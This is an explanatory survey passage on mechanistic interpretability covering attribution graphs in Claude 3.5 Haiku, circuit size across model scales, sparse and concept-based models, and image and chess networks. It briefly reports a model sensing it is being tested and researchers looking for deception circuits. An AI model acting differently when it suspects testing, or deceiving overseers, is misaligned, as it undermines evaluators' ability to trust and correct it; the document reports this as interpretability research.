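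*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this two-step route, in which the model first works out the state.

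Since the graph describes the replacement, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They pushed groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote a capital, and the model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those that promote a capital and left Texas largely unchanged.
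- Suppressing the features that promote a capital led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most persuasive test, Lindsey and colleagues took features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the Texas features. The model then answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if the answer didn't depend on an intermediate representation of the state. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before running the tests, which makes it less likely that they fitted their explanation to the results. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, because their way of intervening on features guarantees some of the agreement between the internal features and the graph.

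### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they write, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In about half of the rhyming poems they studied, they found features for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", that were active before Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet. Changing these features changed the line's ending. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan a rhyme in the other half or the transcoder lacked the right features.

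Ameisen and colleagues measured the replacement model more systematically on a small model with 18 layers. Without error nodes, their largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easy tokens, so agreement might be higher on ordinary text, but the two models' replies would still soon diverge.

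A complete graph is also too large to read. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but the pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. People then group related features by hand. The Dallas diagram, with its handful of labelled boxes, was produced this way, and Lindsey and colleagues stress that it simplifies the mechanism considerably.

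The largest known gap in the graphs is attention. They show what information moved between positions, but not how the model determines where to attend. For example, when the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention. The graphs would miss most of what an induction head does, which is to determine where to attend. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic have since extended the graphs to cover part of this computation, but Barez and colleagues still list attention among the open questions.

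*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a set of direct connections that produce the same output. This can happen because its features can write directly to much later layers, and training rewards the transcoder for keeping few features active. The paper demonstrates the error in a toy model that computes logical functions and whose true mechanism is known, and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. The error would hide intermediate steps, so it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that Haiku represents Texas on the way to Austin. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because this error produces direct connections of that kind.

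Other methods have found the same intermediate step. In *Language model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits through ordinary MLP neurons, without a transcoder. On questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small sets of neurons that handle steps such as getting from the city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons. This supports the Dallas result in a different model. It also complicates the usual account of superposition, because individual neurons seem to be more useful units of analysis than people assumed, at least for some tasks.

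Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode now use attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability results, has published their replications and extensions. But Barez and colleagues count only a few applications of cross-layer transcoders so far, including studies of how a model judges that one number is greater than another and how models handle several languages. They say this is because the transcoders are hard to train and the results are hard to use. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

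### Full explanation or useful parts

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such partial success. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for an approach they call pragmatic interpretability. They doubt that full explanation is needed to make a large difference to safety. They want researchers to choose problems that can be tested on today's models and use whatever method works best, including methods that don't examine a model's internals. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its developers suppressed a direction in the activations connected with the suspicion of being tested, without knowing how that suspicion arises.

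Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious alternative in the same year. Its supporters argue that a partial explanation can't rule anything out. If researchers find no circuits for deception among those they have examined, there may still be some among the rest. A tool that worked on last year's model may also fail on the next for reasons nobody understands. Gao accepts that present methods fall far short of a complete account. He proposes starting with measures of success that the methods can meet now and making them stricter as the methods improve. The eventual aim is to find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

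Gao and colleagues pursued that aim by changing the models. In late 2025 they reported training small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a program with the right kind of quotation mark, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. This is direct evidence that some of the circuits' complexity in ordinary models comes from how people build and train them, not from the text. The sparse models are less efficient, and the researchers had not scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without making them harder to interpret.

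The pragmatists have the better record so far in practical use. That doesn't refute the ambitious view, because even a probe or an adjusted direction that works well can't provide the assurance that supporters of that view want. The two sides mostly agree on how little anyone has explained, but they disagree about whether a much fuller explanation is attainable and how much safety depends on it. People could have the same argument about any network of comparable size, whether or not it processes language, if they relied on it for something important.

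Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, observed that most research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, similarly found that current methods leave many behaviours without a full explanation, often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and are hard to apply to the largest models. They also describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested. Newer methods have made progress on individual prompts and can find small circuits even for the varied questions that real users ask, though a circuit for one question may not apply to another.

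Amodei was more hopeful in 2025. He expected a model to contain millions of circuits. Researchers had found a small number by hand, but he thought automation would speed up the search. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027, and he was willing to bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Progress will be difficult to judge because there is no accepted way to measure what share of a model's computation has been explained. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report their coverage with every finding, but they illustrate the danger of stopping at 30% coverage with a hypothetical in which that figure can be calculated.

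## Whether interpretation gets harder as models grow

A larger language model can be harder to interpret because it has more behaviours to explain, or because each behaviour takes more work to explain. If every behaviour has a circuit of 20 parts, a model with a thousand behaviours takes ten times as much work as a model with a hundred, even though no single explanation is longer. If circuits in the larger model instead have 200 parts, even one simple behaviour takes a long explanation.

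To tell these apart, researchers have to apply the same method to the same behaviour in models of several sizes. This comparison leaves out behaviours that only large models have.

The amount of computation needed to find a circuit is a separate matter. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many methods intervene on one candidate connection at a time, so the computation they need grows with the number of components. If the components are features from a sparse autoencoder, doubling the dictionary roughly quadruples the number of possible connections. But a search that takes a lot of computation can produce a short answer, as it did when Huang and colleagues cut a 16-million-line program to three lines.

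Early comparisons across model sizes were discouraging. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what activates a neuron, then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. They reported that the method worked less well on larger models. In 2024 Leo Gao and others at OpenAI found that sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of activations improve smoothly as their dictionaries grow, but that larger language models need bigger dictionaries for the same accuracy. Neither result shows that any particular behaviour is harder to explain in a larger model. Neurons may be the wrong units to study, and a larger model may need a bigger dictionary simply because it represents more things.

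### The same circuit at several sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia, a family of open models that share a design and training data, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their four tasks were the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, choosing a pronoun that fits an earlier name, ending a range of years with a later year, and matching a verb to its subject. For each model, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt.

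The larger models used much the same algorithm. On the indirect-object task, the steps that Tigges and colleagues found in the 160-million-parameter model also explained most of how models with up to 2.8 billion parameters did the task. (The 70-million-parameter model never learned it.) The differences were small. For example, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked the heads that detect a repeated name in the larger models. Individual heads also changed function during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model suddenly stopped copying names, but other heads took over and the sequence of steps stayed the same.

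The circuits did get bigger, though. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of parts in its circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both indirect objects and verbs, and 0.9 for years. These figures don't show how fast circuits grow, and each rests on a handful of models. The averages also cover every stage of training, and circuit sizes sometimes fluctuated a lot during training. Still, the figures suggest that for simple behaviours, circuits in larger models have more parts but can be described in about the same way, as one would expect if the difference were one of degree.

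A circuit's size also depends on how researchers look for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites studies in which the circuit for a task changed with the search method, the measure of success, how researchers disabled the rest of the model, or the wording of the prompt. Tigges and colleagues kept their method fixed, so their comparison across model sizes is fairer than one that combines circuits from different papers. But they studied one family of models and chose tasks that even small models can do. They think harder tasks could well show different trends, because a model might solve them in more than one way.

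Circuit analysis can find important parts in much larger models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They looked only at how it gets from the right answer to the right letter, not how it knows the answer. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, they picked out 45 with large direct effects on the letter. When they replaced the activations of these 45 with those from a question with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter.

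Explaining what those parts do was harder. Some heads attend to the correct letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads use a general signal for "the *n*th item in a list", and found that three dimensions were enough to describe how the heads choose among A, B, C and D. When they replaced those letters with random ones, the same description recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The heads seem to combine a general rule with something specific to A, B, C and D.

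The Chinchilla study can't show whether the largest model is harder to interpret than a smaller one, because the smaller models can't do the multiple-choice task and so have no working version of the circuit to compare. When they had to choose a letter, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions were right 25% and 26% of the time, about chance, against 68% for the largest. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability appears only in larger models because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data.

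### Whether attention design matters more than size

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that how concentrated a model's circuits are depends more on its attention design than on its size. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a mixture of values from the positions that match best. In the standard design, every head has its own keys and values, while grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set.

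Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped one. Venkatesh switched off each model's heads one by one, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The tasks were naming the indirect object, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. The table gives the number of heads switched off. The last two columns differ in whether the test used the facts each model knew or only those every model in its family knew.

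| Model | Indirect object | Repeated sequence | Facts this model knew | Facts the whole family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | Can't do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The families differ greatly, but size has no consistent effect within them. In Pythia, the number of heads needed for repeated sequences rises slightly with size, while the number needed for facts that the model could recall falls from 135 to 4. The result also depends on whether one counts heads or measures their share of the total. The smallest Pythia model has only 144 heads, so Venkatesh had to remove nearly all of them to destroy its recall of facts. For facts that every model in the family could recall, the largest model required the removal of 93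 of its 1,024 heads, or 9%.

But the experiment can't show that attention design causes the gap. Every Pythia model has one design and every Qwen model has the other, so any other difference between the families could explain the gap. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training recipe. For facts, the prompts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen answering questions. To isolate the effect, someone would have to train matched models with and without grouped attention.

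The count may also favour the grouped design. Disabling one shared set of values affects every head that uses it, which is six or seven heads in these Qwen models. If each step in the count disabled a shared set, the six steps for Qwen2.5 7B on repeated sequences could have disabled up to 42 heads, more than the 28 that Venkatesh switched off in the largest Pythia model.

Another problem with treating a concentrated circuit as an understandable one is that its most important head may not be specific to the task. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both indirect objects and facts was in the first layer. Removing it might spoil information that all the later layers need. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm to the indirect-object task. That shows the first-layer head is important, but not that it does anything specific to names or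 facts.

Venkatesh also reports an abrupt change in how Qwen models recall facts between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence is inconsistent, because the text reports that the smallest model needed eight ablations but the results table lists one. However, in a separate test, switching off all attention in the first layer reduced accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the other two. Still, three models are too few to distinguish an abrupt change from a rapid but continuous one.

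Singh (2026) gives both designs an interpretability score of 6 out of 10 in *Not All Attention Is Equal*. This is weak evidence against Venkatesh, because one rater assigned the scores and they mostly reflect the tools and theories available for each design. The study's most useful result is probably that circuits within one model family don't reliably spread over more attention heads as the models grow.

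### Forcing most weights to zero

To make a model's circuits smaller, researchers can also change how they train it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse models with GPT-2's basic design on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

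They then tested the models on 20 simple choices between two next tokens, such as which closing quotation mark to use. For each task, they removed as many neurons and other small units as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. On average, the remaining circuit had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuit in a comparable dense model.

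The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections, which is small enough to describe completely. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which determines the type of closing mark.

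Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that in a very long list, the other tokens would dilute the average and the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Huang and colleagues' program for nested brackets avoids it because the start marker's share shrinks at the same rate as the bracket signal.

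Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between capability and readability. They enlarged the models by making them wider, which increased the total number of weights. When they kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, the wider model predicted code better and had smaller circuits, which made it easier to read. Widening the model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so fewer neurons need to serve several functions. For example, 10,000 non-zero weights give 1,000 neurons an average of ten connections each, but they give 4,000 neurons only 2.5 each. Allowing more non-zero weights at a fixed width also made the model more capable, but it made the circuits larger.

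Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. So far, sparse models stay readable only up to tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the best dense ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between the two models' activations at each layer. By changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, they could change the dense model's output. These results are preliminary and come from a dense model with only four layers.

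Even when circuits are small, the number of behaviours to explain remains a problem. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. At that rate, one person would need more than 2,700 years to explain a million of the circuits that Amodei expects a model to contain.

### What single weights do

A circuit explains what a weight does for one behaviour, but the same weight may also affect others. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to describe when a single weight matters across the model's training text. They removed one weight at a time and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for where the weight matters, such as "inside quoted speech", and a program tested them.

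Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and the proposed rule is that the weight matters only in quoted speech. If restoring the weight only in quoted speech leaves the loss 0.001 above normal, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere except in quoted speech leaves the loss 0.008 above normal, the other text accounts for 20% of the effect. The rule's score is the lower of 90% and 100% minus 20%, which is 80%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and covers no more than half of the text. Without the limit on coverage, a rule that applied almost everywhere would pass despite being uninformative.

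In the strictest test, a rule had to pass reliably on ten new samples of text. Rules passed for 15% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and 9.6% in a sparse model that a different researcher had trained on simple stories. The figures were 1.5% for a dense model with the same design as the story model and 0.4% for the smallest Pythia model. The abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12–31%.

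This supports the claim that sparse training makes models more readable, and it doesn't depend on choosing convenient behaviours. But most of the non-zero weights still had no reliable short description, even in small models made to be readable. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't compare models of different sizes, so their results can't show whether the share of weights with reliable short descriptions would rise or fall in larger sparse models.

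### Models built around named concepts

The company Guide Labs builds concepts into its models from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's largest model, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. Most of it is a transformer, but before the model scores the possible tokens, a concept module splits the transformer's final vector into three parts. The first is a sum of named concepts from a library of more than 33,000 that the company compiled by labelling training documents. The second is a sum of unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and the third is the remainder.

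Each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. In a made-up example, "guilty" might get 3 points from a concept for criminal law, 1 from an unnamed concept and 0.5 from the remainder, so the two kinds of concept would account for 4 of the 4.5 points, or 89%.

Madsen and colleagues trained models of different sizes, with and without the module, over a roughly thousandfold range of computation. They found that the loss in capability from adding the module didn't grow with scale, and that four measures of interpretability improved. They then used the smaller models to predict Steerling-8B's results, first from total computation alone and then from the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

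| Measure | Better if | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed parts | Lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Share of token scores from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and its top tokens (1–5) | Higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

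Three of the predictions were fairly close with either method. The overlap was lower than the first method predicted, which Madsen and colleagues present as a favourable surprise. But it was more than twice what the second method predicted, and the second method had fitted the smaller models better, so the overlap can't yet be forecast with any confidence.

The company designed these measures for its own model, and training rewards improvement on the first two directly and on the third indirectly. The third also counts unnamed concepts, so a share of 88% doesn't mean that people can name the reasons for that much of a prediction. Some of the improvement with size may come from the fixed library, which may contain too many concepts for the smallest models to use well. The concept module accounts for about 89% of all parameters in a model built on a 10-million-parameter transformer, compared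 with 4% in Steerling-8B.

Some problems with Steerling-8B appeared only at full scale. In the last third of its main training run, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply, which hadn't happened in the smaller trials. In a test near the end of the run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the model towards them. The researchers later changed the training schedule and added a phase that taught the model to respond to such pushes.

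The module explains only the last step of the computation. It can show that a concept for criminal law raised the score of "guilty", but not how the transformer before it, which is still an ordinary network, came to activate that concept. The results are good evidence that a larger model can learn to use a given set of labels at least as well as a smaller one. They don't show that the rest of the larger model's computation is easier to follow, or that 33,000 concepts would be enough for a much more capable model.

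### Olah's valley

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested that interpretation might get harder, then easier, then harder again as models become stronger. Very simple models are easy to understand. Slightly stronger ones might rely on confused mixtures of rules of thumb because they can't represent the right concepts, and still stronger ones might learn clear concepts that people share. Models that exceed human ability might use concepts that people find hard to recognise. In the discussion *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah says that he drew this pattern as a curve for a talk in about 2017, based on a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously.

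His examples were all image networks. A classifier of handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard, but some much larger image networks seemed easier. He calls these observations unsystematic and lists other possible causes, including superposition and overfitting (learning accidental details of the training examples). He also thinks superposition matters more in language models, because their features are usually rarer.

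Neel Nanda objects in the same discussion that tiny transformers turned out to be fairly easy to interpret, unlike tiny image networks. The curve could still be right, since one-layer transformers might belong to its easy beginning and today's language models might all still be in the valley. But the conjecture is hard to test when any model can be placed at whichever point on the curve fits the evidence. Another participant suggests that networks find clean rules more easily when their inputs are separate symbols, whereas image networks must first turn pixels into something meaningful.

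There is little evidence from language models for the middle part of the curve, where stronger models become easier to interpret. The results for Steerling-8B fit it, but that model had its concepts built in. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) provides a more modest example from ordinary models. Language models often split words in less common languages into many tokens and then combine the pieces internally. The paper uses the models' activations to choose words that could become single tokens. In four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, this generally shortened texts more as the models got larger, though the 4-billion-parameter model was an exception. This is probably because small models have fewer layers in which to assemble the words and less capacity for each language. If so, the larger models are easier to use in this way because they contain a clear representation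 that the smaller ones lack.

Tigges and colleagues' results point the other way, since circuits for the same task tended to have more parts in larger models. Their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, so interpretation could still get easier in larger models. Testing the whole curve would require applying one measure of readability to language models ranging from a single layer to the strongest current systems, and nobody seems to have done this. Size is also an imperfect measure of a model's strength, which depends on training too.

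One reader in the discussion suggests that the curve might describe the number of abilities people can explain, rather than the share. People may understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it has few abilities. If the algorithms for simple tasks carry over to larger models, as they largely did in Pythia, much of what researchers have learned will still apply as models grow. The number of abilities they understand could then rise even while the share keeps falling.

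## Large networks that do not process language

If language models are hard to interpret only because they are large, then large networks that process photographs, board games or proteins should be about as hard to interpret. Researchers have tried many of the same methods on all three kinds, but most of the networks they studied are far smaller than a commercial language model.

### Curves, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

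InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, is probably the image network that researchers have examined most closely. It has about 6.8 million parameters and is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture, so a neuron that can detect a curve in one corner can detect it anywhere.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They get most of their input from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each simple curve detector to each full one. When the two detect the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve, so the full detector adds up the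 evidence for short pieces of curve at points along a longer curve. The weights from simple detectors for the opposite orientation are negative at those points.

Suppose the curve passes through five squares of the grid, and each of those squares has a weight of 1 for a piece that bends the right way and −1 for a piece that bends the opposite way. A complete curve scores 5, and a curve with two pieces hidden scores 3. A curve that bends the opposite way scores −5, which ReLU turns into 0.

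In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues tested whether one of these neurons responds to curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron, and the images he labelled as curves mostly had high activations. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. Many of the other images that activated it contained faint curves he had missed. But tiny changes to the angle or radius of a drawn curve could change the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" is a good description of the neuron, though not enough to predict its exact output.

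The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah explained that the team wrote a small Python program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, with no training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Curve Circuits* that these artificial neurons respond much like the trained ones to curves of many sizes and orientations. The explanation is therefore detailed enough to build working curve detectors. It may still leave out some of what the trained network does, because the original detectors have many small weights whose role nobody has worked out.

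In later layers, neurons match concepts less neatly. One neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no separate car neuron, and the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which rarely appear in the same place as cars. Another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single connection between them has to serve 25 pairs of meanings.

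This is superposition, and sparse autoencoders help with it here as they do in language models. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed gaps in the orientations that the curve neurons cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders both found additional curve detectors that fill such gaps and split some of the neurons with mixed meanings into cleaner features.

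In 2020 Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The researchers themselves judged what counted as understanding. Olah also said that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network. InceptionV1 has about one-eighteenth as many parameters as GPT-2 small, so even a fairly small network that processes no language can lack a complete explanation.

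### Matching pictures to units

The InceptionV1 research relied on experts who had spent thousands of hours with one network. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested ordinary people on nine image networks with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. The smallest was InceptionV1, which the paper calls GoogLeNet. Most had trained on about a million photographs, and two on 400 million.

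The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network, where a unit is a neuron or its convolutional equivalent. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. At least 63 people completed 40 trials for each network, and 30 people saw each unit.

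People answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Training on 400 million images didn't raise average accuracy, though it may have made later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder.

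The 80% accuracy overstates how understandable the units are, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply. People had recognised what activates a unit most, but often couldn't predict its response to more typical images.

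Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a problem with the comparison between networks. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out the new image that looked like the weakly activating examples. In the original study, they had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 gains 23 points over its baseline and ViT-B/32 gains about 27, which reverses their order.

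The conclusion about scale is also limited. The largest network had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest and was smaller than GPT-2 small. The test treats each unit as representing one feature, so superposition could hide differences between the networks.

Colin and colleagues designed an experiment that avoids two of these problems. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six image transformers, then showed people where each feature was active in nine example images. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

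| Network | Trained on | Click score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

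ViT-B is a larger version of ViT-S, and people interpreted its features at least as well, so greater size didn't reduce interpretability in this pair. The other four networks are about the size of ViT-B but are general-purpose models with much broader training, and their features were harder to interpret. This is some of the best evidence that broader training can make a network harder to interpret even when size stays the same, but it isn't conclusive because the general-purpose networks also had different training objectives. DINOv3 learned from many more images than DINOv2 and still scored higher on interpretability, perhaps because its training encourages features that respond to small areas of a picture.

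Across the six networks, the click score was higher when the features were more concentrated in one part of the image (a correlation of 0.91). Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable pattern of this kind among single units. Colin and colleagues also report that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs, which is too strong a claim to base on six networks. The correlations for classification and segmentation (marking out the objects in a picture) were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, and a study this small could easily miss a real trade-off.

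People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score and the least agreement. A feature can therefore seem obvious to people who understand it differently or can't predict where it will appear.

Researchers can also test labels for image features without human participants. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each label as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the feature and observing how the network's behaviour changes. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the automatic test that Bills and colleagues had developed for language models. One program captions each patch of an image, and a language model uses the captions to label a feature and predict its activations on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Chiaburu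 and colleagues found that this score didn't correlate with the usual measures of a sparse autoencoder's quality, and that those measures didn't correlate with one another. Whether one image network has more interpretable features than another may therefore depend on the measure.

### Chess concepts and look-ahead

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Even so, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the network's activations. The network therefore did not need human language to develop concepts that people recognise.

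Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked in AlphaZero for concepts that human players don't already have. They represented a concept as a direction in the activations and searched for directions that separated the moves AlphaZero planned to play from alternatives it had considered and rejected. They kept a direction if it helped another AI system learn to choose AlphaZero's moves and seemed to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones.

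Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, and the smallest gain was a single puzzle. Together, they got 13 of 52 puzzles right before studying AlphaZero's answers and 24 of 52 afterwards.

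The study can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts, because it had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles and the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters' comments are more persuasive. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the protection around the enemy king, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster had played a more natural bishop move, but understood the idea after seeing AlphaZero's analysis. On puzzles for that concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four. Another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space, was apparently not learned.

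No existing chess term covers these concepts, so Schut and colleagues could describe them only by their links to familiar ideas such as space and recapturing pieces. But a strong player could sometimes use a concept without a name for it, so a feature that nobody can label may still be understandable to humans.

Researchers have learned more about how a network works internally from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. Its recent networks are transformers that process the 64 squares much as a language model processes tokens. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues studied one of them without the search program that normally explores future moves, so the network had to choose a move in a single forward pass. They selected difficult puzzles in which the network found the best line.

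In these puzzles, activations at squares involved in later moves had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. Some attention heads carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, although they don't explain how it chooses moves in general.

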